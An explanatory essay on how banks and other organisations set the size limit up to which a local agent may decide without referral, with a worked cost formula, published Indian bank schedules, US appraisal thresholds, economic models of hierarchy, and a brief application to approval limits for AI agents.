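# How to set the limit on a local agent's authority when central attention is costly

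## What a delegation limit is and what it trades off

A delegation limit is the largest case that a local agent may decide without asking. Larger cases go to a central authority. Banks set such limits on loans, insurers on claims, and most sizeable firms on purchases. The limit is usually a single sum of money. Whoever chooses it is trading off the time the central authority spends on cases the local agent could have handled against the losses on cases the local agent handles worse than the central authority would have.

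For example, a bank might have a branch in a small town and a head office in a distant city. Every borrower goes first to the branch, where the manager meets them, reads their accounts and perhaps visits their premises. The manager approves or rejects loans up to a set limit, and writes up larger ones for a credit analyst at head office to decide. Sending a case to head office in this way is called a referral. Economists would call head office the principal, meaning the party whose money is at risk and who sets the rules, and the branch its agent.

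Head office employs only a few analysts. If it sets the limit very low, they will spend time on small loans, such as a baker's loan for a delivery van, that the branch manager would probably have decided the same way. If it sets the limit very high, the manager alone will decide whether to lend a developer enough to buy a warehouse, and one mistake on a loan of that size can cost the bank more than years of mistakes on van loans.

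### A published schedule

Real banks have many levels and so many limits. Canara Bank's *Maximum Credit sanctioning powers to various authorities*, an undated schedule from a large state-owned Indian bank, lists eighteen. To sanction a credit is to approve it, and the amounts are in lakh, an Indian unit of 100,000. The main lines, with some grades of committee merged, look like this:

| Who may approve | Largest credit (lakh rupees) | In rupees |
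|---|---|---|
| Head of a small branch | 25 | 2.5 million |
| Head of a medium branch | 50 | 5 million |
| Head of a large branch | 75 | 7.5 million |
| Chief manager | 300 | 30 million |
| Assistant general manager | 500 | 50 million |
| Committees at a regional office (three grades) | 500; 1,000; 2,500 | 50 to 250 million |
| Committees at a circle, a larger territorial division (three grades) | 500; 1,500; 3,500 | 50 to 350 million |
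| General managers' committees (three grades) | 6,000; 7,500; 10,000 | 600 million to 1 billion |
| Executive director's committee | 20,000 | 2 billion |
| Credit approval committee of the board | 80,000 | 8 billion |
| Management committee of the board | above 80,000 | no ceiling |

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a bank for a loan of 40 lakh rupees. The manager of a small branch has to send the request to a higher office because it exceeds the manager's authority. The manager of a medium branch has a higher limit and can decide the same request that afternoon.

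Each figure caps one level's authority and so determines which requests go to the levels above. If Canara raised the small-branch figure from 25 to 50 lakh, small branches would decide every request between those amounts instead of sending it up. To judge that change, the bank would have to consider the branches, what staff at higher levels had been contributing to those cases, and how they would use the time saved.

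According to a note under the schedule, the maximum varies with the borrower's risk rating, the type of credit and the security (assets the bank can claim if the borrower does not repay), so the amount in the table does not determine the limit by itself.

Other Indian banks publish similar schedules with very different limits. In KGB's *Maximum Credit sanctioning powers to various authorities*, branch heads may approve between 10 and 60 lakh, depending on the category of the branch, and the highest limit is 500 lakh, for the chairman's committee. An assistant general manager at Canara can approve as much as that committee. So the right limit varies by organisation, depending on how many people it has, what they know, and what else needs their attention.

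The schedules also differ in what they count. KGB excludes loans against deposits, gold loans and several other types from its schedule. That makes sense if the purpose is to ration scrutiny, because a bank that already holds the borrower's deposit has little to lose however large the loan is. Bank of Baroda sets one ceiling for its committees on lending to a single borrower and a higher one on lending to the borrower's whole group. Under Repco Bank's *Delegation of Powers*, the credit committee may approve up to 2,000 lakh. It may also give an existing borrower 25 per cent more than the limits a higher body has already approved, so the higher body does not have to review the borrower again for a modest increase.

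International guidance describes this arrangement but gives no figures, so a bank would have to work out for itself whether its small branches should have a limit of 25 lakh or 40 lakh. *General credit risk management* (2026), from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where the world's bank supervisors agree common standards, asks that approval authority be in proportion to the expertise of the people who hold it. It notes that banks typically combine individual signatures, joint signatures and committees according to the size and nature of the credit. Canara's ladder fits that description, with single managers at the bottom and committees above them.

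### The four quantities

The right limit depends on four quantities. The first is the cost of a central decision, which includes the analyst's hours and the manager's work in writing up the case. It can also include the harm from delay if borrowers give up or go elsewhere while they wait. The second is the cost of a local decision, which is normally lower because the branch manager has already met the borrower and has the papers. Only the difference between these two costs affects the limit, since somebody has to decide the case either way.

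The third quantity is the quality gap, which is the extra expected loss, per dollar of a case, when the branch decides instead of head office. "Expected" means averaged over many cases of the same kind, since any one loan may turn out well or badly whoever approved it. The loss covers both lending to someone who does not repay and turning away someone who would have.

The gap may be positive or negative. Head office may have better-trained analysts and may have seen a thousand warehouses where the branch manager has seen two. But the branch manager may know that this developer pays suppliers late, or that he once sold his own car to meet a payroll. Such soft information is hard to write down and pass on, so much of it never reaches head office. If the branch decides better than head office, the gap is negative, and referring the case costs more and produces a worse decision.

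When the gap is positive, it makes sense to base the limit on size because the benefit of a better decision grows faster with the loan than the analyst time needed to make it. A loan for a warehouse takes an analyst longer to assess than a loan for a van, but not a hundred times longer. The money at risk may well be a hundred times greater, and a given quality gap per dollar then does a hundred times the damage. At some size, referral therefore becomes worthwhile. (Calculating that size takes a short formula and an estimate of each quantity.) If the gap is zero or negative at every size, no loan is large enough to refer on these grounds, and a bank that keeps a limit anyway needs some other reason for it, such as distrust of the branch's motives.

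The last quantity is the distribution of case sizes, or how many cases there are of each size. Without it, a bank cannot tell how much work a given limit will create. FFIEC's *Findings from Analysis of Nationwide Summary Statistics for 2024 Community Reinvestment Act*, a summary from the council of US federal banking regulators, covers the small business loans that the larger American banks reported for 2024. Of the loans these banks made, 95 per cent were for less than $100,000, but those loans accounted for 44.5 per cent of the dollars. A bank with the same mix of loans and a limit of $100,000 would therefore refer one loan in twenty to head office, which would still decide on more than half of the money.

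Moving a limit a short way changes the treatment only of cases near the limit, so the effect depends on their density, meaning how many cases there are per unit of size. A table from the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits, sorts the same loans into three size bands, which give rough densities. On average, there were about 830,000 loans for each $10,000 of size up to $100,000, about 16,000 between $100,000 and $250,000, and only about 2,500 from there to $1 million. Raising a limit by $10,000 therefore frees far more central time where cases are dense than where they are sparse. Small effects still add up over a larger increase, and moving the limit from $100,000 to $250,000 would cut referrals by more than half, from about 434,000 loans to about 191,000.

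These figures are an imperfect guide to a branch's workload. They count only the loans that banks made, but a branch also has to deal with the applicants it turns away. They also leave out every loan above $1 million, and so omit the tail of the distribution, where loans are rare and very large and where much of the money in bank lending is.

*Outstanding credit of scheduled commercial banks according to size of credit limit*, an old and undated table from the Reserve Bank of India (the central bank), does include the tail of large loans. It covers about 131 million accounts. Some 34,000 of them, roughly one in 3,900, had credit limits above 250 million rupees, and these held 48 per cent of the money outstanding. Accounts with limits of up to 2.5 million rupees, the same 25 lakh that the head of a small Canara branch may approve, made up 99 per cent of the total and held 27 per cent of the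 money. The comparison is loose, since the table covers the whole banking system and probably comes from a different year than Canara's schedule. Still, it shows why a delegation limit can work. Because about 1 per cent of accounts hold nearly three quarters of the credit, the lowest level of managers can decide nearly every case while senior people still see most of the money. If loans were all of similar size, a bank could not spare its head office most of the cases without also keeping most of the money out of its view.

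### Rules that resemble a delegation limit

Banks have several other rules that involve a maximum sum, and it is easy to run them together.

A delegation limit determines who in the bank can approve a loan, and a loan above it may still be good business. A legal lending limit, by contrast, caps how much the bank may lend to one borrower. Supervisors impose it, and no one in the bank, however senior, can approve a loan that exceeds it. Banks also set their own caps on each borrower or group of connected borrowers. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision says these caps should generally be binding and should not depend on what customers ask for.

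A budget caps a total over a period. A branch with a lending budget of 500 lakh for the year must stop lending once it reaches that total, even if every loan was small. A branch with a delegation limit of 25 lakh and no budget could make two hundred loans of that size without referring any of them. The delegation limit therefore doesn't protect against many small misjudgements in the same direction, which can add up to a large one.

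A bank can review lending decisions after they are made. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wants people independent of the business side to do this, because so many individuals in a bank have the power to grant credit. A review can show that a manager is careless and lead head office to retrain the manager or lower the limit, but it usually can't recover money the borrower has already spent. Reviewers can check a sample of loans, whereas a delegation limit requires a central decision on every case above it. The two work best together, since reviewing small loans also shows head office how the branch uses its authority.

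### The exception principle

The idea that managers should see only some of what happens below them is more than a century old. In *Shop Management*, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911) called it the "exception principle", and it later became known as management by exception. He described the head of a large firm sitting behind "an ocean of letters and reports", convinced that he must initial every one and that this keeps him in close touch with the business. Taylor proposed that the manager receive only condensed reports comparing results with past averages or set standards. An assistant would review these first and point out the especially good and especially bad exceptions. Taylor thought the manager could then understand the state of the business in a few minutes and spend the rest of the day on broad policy and on studying the character and fitness of the important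 men under him.

Taylor was writing about reports on work already under way, and his exceptions were departures from the normal. A delegation limit also saves central attention by passing up only the exceptions, but it applies to decisions not yet made and usually defines an exception by size. Size is convenient because anyone can read it off a loan application form, but it is a crude measure of how unusual a loan is. A branch has to refer a large loan upward even if it is an ordinary one to an excellent customer, yet it can decide on a very odd loan itself if the amount is small.

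Crude rules may perform better than one would expect. Penno (2022), in *A Positive Theory of Accounting-Based Management by Exception*, modelled a firm that does its careful thinking early, when it draws up the budget, and then gives managers thresholds so they don't have to retrieve all the detail behind it. He found a rule with fixed thresholds that performed nearly as well as a policy in which planners passed on everything they knew. The model also suggested that less important activities may deserve tighter thresholds, contrary to the accountant's habit of looking hardest at the largest items. This is a theoretical result about budgets and doesn't establish that any particular bank's loan limits are good, but it gives some reason to take a fixed number seriously as a way of passing instructions down.

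Taylor's principle lacks a way to determine where the exceptions begin. Economists later addressed this by asking when a decision should move up the hierarchy. Their answer depends on whether those higher up would decide this kind of case better, given what they know and want, and on the demands on their time. A head-office analyst who takes on another case has less attention for the rest, so it may make sense to leave a case with the branch even when head office would decide it better.

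### The same question for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on behalf of a person or firm, for example by running commands or making payments. It may have to stop and ask for approval before taking some of these actions.

The agent is then in the position of the branch. It sees every case first, and the person it works for has limited time and would gain little from an agent that asked about everything. If it never asked, that person would learn of an expensive mistake only afterwards. The quality gap can again favor either one, since the person may have preferences they never told the agent about, while the agent may have read a long file that the person will only skim.

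*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents an economic model in which a principal can give a decision to either a human agent or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants, the reverse of the usual worry about AI, but the human needs a motive to put effort into learning what each option is worth. When the principal wants that effort, the principal is more likely to give the human the authority and invests less in making the AI reliable. The model assigns authority to one of the two parties, whereas a delegation limit divides the cases between them. It still shows that a principal should not always choose the seemingly better decision-maker, because the allocation also changes how hard people work.

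A payment limit works almost the same way for an agent as it does in banking. The agent may spend up to some amount and must ask before spending more. But a command that deletes a folder has no price, so anyone setting a limit on such actions first has to decide what would make one large.

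## Calculating the limit when central time has a fixed price

Suppose head office can hire as many analyst hours as it wants at a fixed hourly cost. The bank can then consider each loan separately, because giving one loan to an analyst takes no attention away from the others.

In the example used from here on, an analyst needs 4 hours to decide a loan at $90 an hour, so a central decision costs the bank $360. The branch manager already knows the borrower and needs 1 hour at $60. The quality gap is 0.5 per cent of the loan. The gap would be this size if the branch made one more bad loan per hundred than head office would have, and the bank lost half the money on that loan.

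On a $10,000 loan for a van, the gap costs the bank $50 on average. Adding $60 for the branch's time brings the cost of a branch decision to $110, compared with $360 for head office. On a $400,000 loan for a warehouse, the gap costs $2,000, so the bank should pay for the analyst. The two options cost the same at $60,000, where the branch's $60 of time and $300 of expected loss add up to $360.

In symbols, let c_L be the cost of a local decision, c_C the cost of a central one, d the quality gap and x the size of the loan. The branch should decide as long as c_L + d·x is less than c_C. The best limit, t*, is the size at which they are equal:

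t* = (c_C − c_L) / d

The limit is the extra cost of asking divided by the gain from asking per dollar of the loan. With the example's figures, it is $300 / 0.005, or $60,000.

A bank can also use the formula to find the quality gap its current limit implies. With these costs, a limit of $200,000 implies a gap of $300 / $200,000, or 0.15 per cent. If the bank's credit managers think the gap is nearer 1 per cent, they should either lower the limit or be able to give another reason for it.

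All of this assumes that a decision costs about the same whatever the size of the loan. That can't be exactly true, but the formula only requires that costs rise more slowly than loan size, and there is old evidence that they do. *Small Business Borrowing from Large and Small Banks* cites a 1983 study by Murphy, which used cost data from 340 American banks and credit information on 21,669 loans. It found economies of scale in average loan size, so small loans cost relatively more to make. A later part of this section lets the cost of review grow.

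### Why the number of loans drops out

When central time has a fixed price, the limit does not depend on how many loans there are of each size. Even if a great many borrowers want about $50,000, their number does not affect whether head office should see those loans.

It doesn't, and three kinds of loan are enough to show why.

| Loan | Share of loans | Cost if the branch decides | Cost if head office decides |
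|---|---|---|---|
| Van, $10,000 | 80% | $110 | $360 |
| Shop refit, $50,000 | 17% | $310 | $360 |
| Warehouse, $400,000 | 3% | $2,060 | $360 |

The bank should refer only the warehouse loans to head office. With 10,000 loans a year, that policy costs $1.515 million, compared with $2.025 million for leaving every loan to the branch and $3.6 million for sending every loan to head office. Referring the shop refits as well would add $50 for each of 1,700 refits, or $85,000, bringing the total to $1.6 million.

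If shop refits instead made up 40 per cent of loans and vans 57 per cent, the branch should still decide the refits, because $310 is still less than $360. The share of loans multiplies both sides of that comparison, so it doesn't change which is larger. It does make referring the refits a bigger mistake than before, now costing $200,000 a year.

For loans of every size the argument needs a little calculus. Let N be the number of loans a year and f(x) the density at size x, expressed as a share of all loans per dollar of size. With a limit of t, the total expected cost is

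C(t) = N × [ ∫₀ᵗ (c_L + d·x) f(x) dx + ∫ₜ^∞ c_C f(x) dx ]

The first integral adds up the loans the branch decides, with their losses, and the second adds up the loans head office decides. Raising the limit slightly moves the loans at size t from the second integral to the first, so the rate at which cost changes is

C′(t) = N f(t) × (c_L + d·t − c_C)

At the best limit this is zero. The density f(t) multiplies the whole bracket, so wherever there are loans, the bracket must be zero, which gives the formula above. If d is positive, the bracket is negative below t* and positive above it, so t* minimizes the cost.

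Raising the example's limit from $60,000 to $61,000 would move about six loans a year from head office to the branch, given the distribution of loan sizes described below. Each move would save $300 of time and add about $302.50 of expected loss, so the bank would lose about $2.50 per loan, or $15 a year. With six hundred such loans, the bank would lose about $1,500 a year, but the loss on each would still be about $2.50.

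The result depends on central time having a fixed price. If head office can't buy more hours, a newly referred loan pushes another out of the queue, and the distribution of loan sizes then affects the best limit.

### What the distribution does determine

The distribution of loan sizes determines how much work a limit creates and how much money it saves. The example uses a Pareto distribution, which is often used for quantities with many small values and a few enormous ones. No loan is smaller than $5,000, and the share of loans larger than x is (5,000/x) raised to the power 1.5. When x doubles, that share falls to about 35 per cent of its previous value. The average loan is $15,000, so 10,000 loans a year total $150 million.

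With a limit of $60,000, head office decides about 241 loans, which make up 2.4 per cent of all loans and 29 per cent of the money. Deciding them takes about 960 hours, roughly half of one analyst's working year. The bank's total cost is about $1.21 million, made up of $586,000 for the branches' time, $533,000 of losses from the quality gap, and $87,000 for analysts.

| Limit | Loans referred | Share of money referred | Yearly cost |
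|---|---|---|---|
| None referred | 0 | 0% | $1.350m |
| $240,000 | 30 | 14% | $1.251m |
| $120,000 | 85 | 20% | $1.222m |
| $60,000 | 241 | 29% | $1.206m |
| $40,000 | 442 | 35% | $1.217m |
| $30,000 | 680 | 41% | $1.248m |
| $20,000 | 1,250 | 50% | $1.350m |
| All referred | 10,000 | 100% | $3.600m |

The best limit saves $144,000 a year compared with leaving everything to the branches. It avoids $217,000 of losses but requires an extra $72,000 of time.

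Cost changes very little near the best limit. Any limit between $50,000 and $75,000 is within about $2,400 a year of the minimum, so a bank loses almost nothing by rounding to a convenient number. Further away, setting the limit too low is more expensive than setting it too high. Half the best value costs $42,000 a year and double costs $17,000, because there are many more loans around $30,000 than around $120,000. At $20,000, the referrals cost as much as they save. A limit below that is worse than having no central review, even though head office decides every referred loan better than the branch would.

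Changing the shape of the distribution leaves the limit at $60,000 but changes how much it saves. If the exponent were 2 instead of 1.5, large loans would be rarer, and the same limit would send 69 loans to the central credit department and save $21,000. With an exponent of 1.2, it would send 507 loans and save $760,000. A bank therefore needs to know its distribution well when deciding whether a central credit department is worth having, but can largely ignore it when setting the limit.

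Large loans probably hold a greater share of the money in real lending than in the example. Loans under $100,000 make up 99 per cent of the example's loans and hold 78 per cent of its money, whereas in the 2024 American figures given earlier they made up 95 per cent of loans and held under half the money. Mills and McCarthy (2016), in *State of Small Business Lending*, describe loans under $250,000 as the size most small firms seek. They also report that 54 per cent of small employers with debt owed less than $100,000, so many owed more. A firm's total debt may include several loans, so the comparison is loose, but it also suggests that large loans matter more than they do in the example. The savings in the table are therefore probably too low for an actual commercial lender, but the $60,000 is unaffected.

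### Changing the inputs

The limit rises in proportion to the extra cost of a central decision and falls in proportion to the quality gap.

| Change to the example | Limit | Loans referred |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $60,000 | 241 |
| Analyst needs 2 hours | $24,000 | 951 |
| Analyst needs 6 hours | $96,000 | 119 |
| Branch needs 2 hours | $48,000 | 336 |
| Gap is 1% | $30,000 | 680 |
| Gap is 0.25% | $120,000 | 85 |
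| Gap is 0.1% | $300,000 | 22 |
| Bank makes 20,000 loans a year | $60,000 | 481 |

The bank can easily measure the hours by timing them. The gap, d, is much harder to estimate, because the bank would have to know how the same loans would have turned out under the other decision-maker. A plausible range for d could easily cover a factor of ten, so most of the uncertainty about the limit comes from it.

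A bank that is unsure of d should put its average estimate into the formula, because for any given limit the expected loss is proportional to d. Suppose it thinks 0.25 per cent and 1 per cent are equally likely. The average is 0.625 per cent, so the best limit is $48,000. If the bank knew d, the best limit would be $120,000 at 0.25 per cent and $30,000 at 1 per cent. The $48,000 limit is below their midpoint of $75,000 because a mistake costs more when the gap is wide, so the higher estimate affects the limit more.

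The price of an hour of central time should include the value of what the central decision-maker would otherwise have done with it. *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms*, a study of how chief executives delegate financial decisions to the managers below them, finds that they delegate more when recent acquisitions distract them and less when they have been in the job a long time or have a background in finance. Both patterns fit the formula. An acquisition raises the price of the chief executive's time, which raises the limit, while knowledge widens the gap between the chief executive and the division, which lowers the limit. The patterns also fit other explanations, such as long-serving executives liking to decide things.

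So far the example has ignored the time the branch spends writing up a loan it refers. If the write-up takes an hour, the branch saves no time by referring. The extra cost of a central decision is then the full $360, so the limit rises to $72,000 and head office sees 183 loans instead of 241. A bank that ignored the write-up and kept its limit at $60,000 would lose less than $2,000 a year, again because cost changes so little near the best limit.

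Delay is potentially more serious. The same problem arises in referrals between doctors. Kifmann and Griebenow model a family doctor who can treat a patient or send them to a more expensive specialist, and consider how the cost of waiting affects their results. Waiting can cost a bank money in two ways, which enter the formula in different places.

Some of the cost of delay is the same for every referral. If staff spend $40 worth of time answering calls from each waiting borrower, that adds to the numerator and raises the limit from $72,000 to $80,000. But a bank also loses borrowers who get tired of waiting. Suppose 5 per cent go elsewhere, and each would have brought in a profit of 2 per cent of the loan. Delay then costs an average of 0.1 per cent of the loan. This cost grows with the size of the loan, as the benefit of a better decision does, so it comes off the quality gap, leaving 0.4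 per cent. Without the cost of the calls, the limit is $360 / 0.004, or $90,000.

If delay cost 0.5 per cent of the loan, it would cancel the quality gap, and no loan would be large enough to be worth referring. A bank with slow analysts may therefore gain more from speeding them up than from debating where to set the limit.

### How regulators set a similar limit

American rules on property valuation set a similar limit. When a bank makes a loan above a certain amount against commercial property, it must get an appraisal from a licensed or certified appraiser. For a loan of that amount or less, it may use an "evaluation", a less formal estimate that doesn't require one. The appraisal, which is the expensive check, corresponds to head office, and the evaluation corresponds to the branch.

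In *Real Estate Appraisals* (2018), three bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, raised this limit from $250,000 to $500,000. They had received more than 200 comments, and most of the arguments in them concern one or other term of the formula. Some were about the extra cost of the check. Supporters of a higher limit said that appraisals took time and money and that a shortage of rural appraisers was delaying loans, while opponents replied that appraisals are fairly cheap. Opponents also said that the appraiser is the only person involved with no interest in the sale going through, which would make d large. One supporter said that banks understand local property values better than appraisers from elsewhere, which would make d small or even negative.

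The regulators adjusted the existing limit for property prices rather than combining these arguments into an estimate of cost and benefit. In their experience, the existing limit had not endangered banks. According to the index they used, a property that sold for $250,000 in June 1994 would have sold for about $760,000 in December 2016. Because these prices are volatile, they started from the low point of March 2010, about $424,000, and followed a cautious trend to about $509,000 at the end of 2017.

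Raising the limit in line with property prices makes sense only if the extra cost of an appraisal has risen as fast. A bank that lends twice as much against the same building has twice as much to lose from a bad valuation, so with d unchanged, higher prices alone are no reason to check less often. If the extra cost of an appraisal over an evaluation had risen by only 50 per cent, the formula would have moved the limit from $250,000 to $375,000. Some commenters made a related objection, that the original $250,000 had not come from any adjustment for prices. But the law lets regulators set a limit as long as it doesn't threaten the safety and soundness of banks. They don't have to find the cheapest one, and many different limits could pass that test.

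The same rules set a limit of $1 million for business loans that the borrower will repay mainly from something other than selling or renting out property. The higher limit makes sense because the property is only a fallback for these loans, so a mistake in valuing it does less harm and d is smaller.

In *Real Estate Appraisals* (2020), the NCUA, which regulates American credit unions, gave another kind of reason for proposing a $400,000 limit for home loans. The new limit would exempt about the same number and dollar volume of transactions from appraisal as the $250,000 limit did when it was set in 2001. This reason depends on the distribution of loan sizes, which drops out of the formula. The volume exempted is a good measure of how much paperwork a change will save and how much lending will lose the stricter check. It can't show which loans need an appraisal, unless appraisers are so scarce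 that the number of appraisals has to stay the same.

### When one cutoff is the wrong rule

The formula gives a sensible limit when the branch decides more cheaply than head office and its mistakes cost more as loans get larger. If the branch is cheaper but d is negative, the formula gives a negative dollar amount, which is unlikely to be mistaken for a limit.

The formula is more misleading when head office is also the cheaper of the two. Suppose head office scores loan applications by computer at $20 each, compared with $60 for the manager's hour, and the manager's knowledge of borrowers makes the branch's decisions better by 0.2 per cent of the loan. The top and bottom of the formula are now both negative, so it still gives a positive limit, $20,000. That is the right boundary, but head office should decide the loans below it and the branch those above it, because the manager's better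 judgement isn't worth the extra $40 on small loans. Using $20,000 as a normal delegation limit, with the larger loans going to head office, would cost the bank more than any other limit.

The gap may also not grow with loan size. Let D(x) be the extra expected loss, in dollars, when the branch decides a loan of size x. Head office should decide the loan whenever D(x) exceeds c_C − c_L, which is $300 in the basic example. There, D(x) is 0.5 per cent of x, so it rises steadily and passes $300 once. If D(x) were the same for every loan, say because the branch's mistakes were clerical errors that cost $200 each to correct, a size limit would be useless because the bank should refer either every loan or none. At $200 it should refer none, since the extra loss is less than $300.

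D(x) can also rise and then fall. Suppose, in the example with three kinds of loan, that the branch is bad at judging shop refits, with a gap of 1 per cent, while warehouse loans go to established companies with audited accounts and have a gap of 0.05 per cent. The extra loss is then $500 on a refit and $200 on a warehouse. Head office should see the refits and leave the warehouses to the branch, which no size limit can achieve. The best single limit refers both and costs $1.60 million a year, about $30,000 more than the right division, which costs $1.57 million. Whether that saving justifies a more complicated rule depends on how much trouble the rule would cause. Some exceptions are simple enough to write down. The Indian schedule described earlier, for example, leaves loans against deposits out of its limits altogether.

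The cost of a central decision may also grow with the size of the loan. If an analyst's review costs $360 plus 0.1 per cent of the loan, the 0.1 per cent is subtracted from the gap, as the cost of losing borrowers was, and the limit in the basic example rises to $75,000. More often the cost rises in steps. The Financial Brand's *Simplify and Streamline Bloated Processes Choking Business Lending*, a trade article, reports a research firm's simplified scheme for community lenders: an application form alone for loans below $100,000, light underwriting (the assessment of a borrower's credit) up to $1 million, and full underwriting above that.

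When the cost of a central review rises in steps, the calculation can produce a rule that no bank would or should adopt. Suppose that in the basic example a central review costs $360 for loans up to $1 million and $6,000 for larger ones, and that the gap stays at 0.5 per cent. A loan of $1.1 million would gain $5,500 from a central decision, which is less than the extra $5,940 it would cost. By this calculation, head office should decide loans from $60,000 to $1 million, the branch should decide those from $1 million to $1.188 million, and head office should decide anything larger. Head office should instead give the $1.1 million loan a lighter review, because the $6,000 one isn't worth buying.

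### Adding a regional office

To see whether a level between the branch and head office is worthwhile, suppose that deciding a loan at a regional office costs $200 and that the quality gap with head office is 0.2 per cent.

The branch's cost starts low and rises quickly with the size of the loan. Head office's cost starts high and stays flat. The regional office's cost starts between the two and rises more slowly than the branch's. The bank should use whichever office is cheapest for each loan size. The branch and the regional office cost the same where 60 + 0.005x = 200 + 0.002x, at about $46,700. The regional office and head office cost the same where 200 + 0.002x = 360, at $80,000. So the branch should decide loans up to about $46,700, the regional office should decide loans between that and $80,000, and head office should decide larger ones.

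The same calculation works for any number of levels. Each level's limit is the extra cost of a decision one level up, divided by the difference between the two levels' gaps. The limits must increase from each level to the next. If they don't, one of the levels is never the cheapest for any loan, and the bank should leave it out and recalculate.

That happens here if the regional office costs $260 instead of $200. The branch would then be cheaper than the region up to about $66,700, and head office would be cheaper than the region above $50,000. The region would never be the best choice, so the bank should go back to a single limit of $60,000. The regional office is worth using only if it costs less than $240, because at $60,000 the branch and head office both cost $360, and the region's own gap costs $120.

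Even at $200, the gain is very small. With the example's distribution, the region would decide about 194 loans a year and head office 156, and the total cost would fall by about $3,900. The saving is $40 on a loan of exactly $60,000 and falls to zero at either end of the region's range. The total would not pay the rent on an office, but a bank with a hundred times as many loans would save about $386,000, which might be enough. The distribution and volume of loans do matter here, because an extra level has fixed costs that the bank must spread over the loans it decides.

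These figures apply only if a large loan goes straight to the level that will decide it. In many banks, the region would first check a loan bound for head office and add a recommendation. If that costs $50, a decision by head office costs $410 in total, and the region's limit should rise from $80,000 to $105,000. Each additional level that checks a loan on its way up adds another such cost.

### Garicano's hierarchy

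In the calculation so far, each level has a fixed quality of judgement. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, asked how the people at each level should acquire their knowledge. Learning takes effort, and so does finding the person who knows the answer to a given problem. He showed that a hierarchy is a natural solution. The workers at the bottom learn to deal with the most common or easiest problems and pass on the rest. Each of those moves up until it reaches someone who can solve it, so the specialists higher up spend their time on exceptional problems.

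This resembles a delegation limit, except that the answer also depends on how often each kind of case occurs. The bank pays for an analyst's time on every loan, whereas a manager can apply the same training to every similar loan afterwards. Suppose a yearly course costing $3,000 would enable a branch manager to judge restaurant loans as well as head office does. The branch could then decide the restaurant loans it now refers, saving $300 on each, so the course is worth paying for if the branch refers more than ten a year. That is why the people at the bottom of Garicano's hierarchy learn the common problems. It also suggests that a bank can change d, since training a branch in the kind of loan it sees most often narrows the gap for those loans and raises the right limit.

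The gains from organising work this way can be large. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard estimated a model of such hierarchies using data on American lawyers' earnings and how they organise their work. They concluded that working hierarchically raises the profession's output by at least 30 per cent. That figure depends on the model's accuracy, because no one observed the same lawyers working both ways, but Garicano and Hubbard found that the patterns in earnings and assignments generally fit the model's main predictions.

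Researchers in service operations study a similar two-level arrangement. *Gatekeeping under Congestion* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2020) gives the examples of an emergency department, a general help desk and a local computer repair shop, where the first person a customer meets handles simple requests and refers complex ones to a more expensive specialist. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a gatekeeper whose chance of success falls as problems get more complex, and derives the best referral rate from the costs of treatment by the gatekeeper and by the specialist.

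In a simple version with the example's costs, the gatekeeper can attempt a problem for $60, and if the attempt fails, the specialist solves it for $360. A successful attempt saves the $360, so trying first is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in six. This rule holds only when a failed attempt does no harm beyond the wasted $60 and everyone can see that it has failed. A technician knows when the computer still won't start, but a branch manager who approves a bad loan usually finds out a year or two later, when the borrower stops paying and it is too late to refer the loan. The bank therefore has to choose which loans go to head office before anyone knows which ones the branch would get wrong.

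## Finding out whether head office decides better: evidence from bank lending

The $60,000 limit in the example depends on a quality gap of 0.5 per cent, which is so far only assumed. The gap is hard to measure because the bank never sees how a loan would have turned out under the other decision-maker. It is harder still because the branch manager gathers most of the information even when head office decides, and he may then gather less or slant what he reports.

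Suppose the bank gives an analyst the files on loans that branches have already decided, and finds that her choices would have saved 0.5 per cent of the money. It then starts sending her new loans of this kind to decide. If managers now visit fewer premises before writing up a loan, and the thinner files cost the bank 0.2 per cent, the gap to use in setting the limit is 0.3 per cent, which gives a limit of $100,000.

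### What the branch learns and what it reports

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). Head office has formal authority over a warehouse loan. If the analyst signs whatever the manager recommends, the manager has real authority, but only as long as she doesn't know enough to overrule him. An agent who expects a superior to overrule him has less reason to find things out.

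Suppose visiting a borrower costs the manager the equivalent of $60 in effort, and acting on what he learns is worth $100 to him in reputation and prospects. If he decides the loan himself, he makes the visit. If head office disregards his findings half the time, the visit is worth only $50 to him, so he doesn't make it. The bank then loses the information even on loans where the analyst would have followed his advice.

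When a head office has too many branches to watch, managers know it will rarely interfere, which gives them more reason to gather information. But a manager may also use this freedom for his own ends. Older theories of supervision predict the opposite effect on effort, since someone who knows that a superior will check his work may take more care over it. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether referral makes the branch better or worse informed.

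Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, added that the effect depends on the kind of information. A manager can send head office audited accounts that anyone there can read, but he can't prove that a developer is honest. If someone else will decide, time spent judging the developer's character is largely wasted, so he collects figures instead. On this view, hierarchies do well where the useful information is hard, like the accounts, and small units with their own authority do better where it is soft, like a judgment of character.

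In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared asking a manager who already has the information for a report with letting him decide. Suppose the right loan for a borrower could be anything from zero to $100,000, with every size equally likely. Only the manager knows the right size, and he always wants to lend $10,000 more than head office would. If he decides, every loan is $10,000 too large.

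If he reports instead, head office can't trust an exact figure. It would subtract $10,000, and he would expect that and add more, until the figure was useless. The most he can credibly report is "small" or "large". Head office then lends $15,000 or $65,000, and he reports "small" whenever the right loan is below $30,000. (At exactly $30,000 he would like to lend $40,000, which is equally far from $15,000 and $65,000, so he gains nothing by lying.) The average error is $14,500, compared with $10,000 if he decides.

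Head office could not trust any report from a manager who wanted to lend $30,000 too much. It would do best to ignore him and lend everyone $50,000, for an average error of $25,000. So delegating works better than asking for a report as long as the manager and head office don't disagree too much about how much to lend, and capping what the manager may lend can work better than either.

These arguments suggest dividing the quality gap into three parts, each measured per dollar of the loan:

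d = e + m − s

Here e is what head office saves through better training and wider experience, m is what it saves by stopping loans the branch would make for reasons of its own, and s is the cost of the information the branch fails to learn or pass on because it no longer decides. In the example, the gap of 0.5 per cent might come from an e of 0.6, an m of 0.1 and an s of 0.2. The gap is negative whenever s is larger than e + m.

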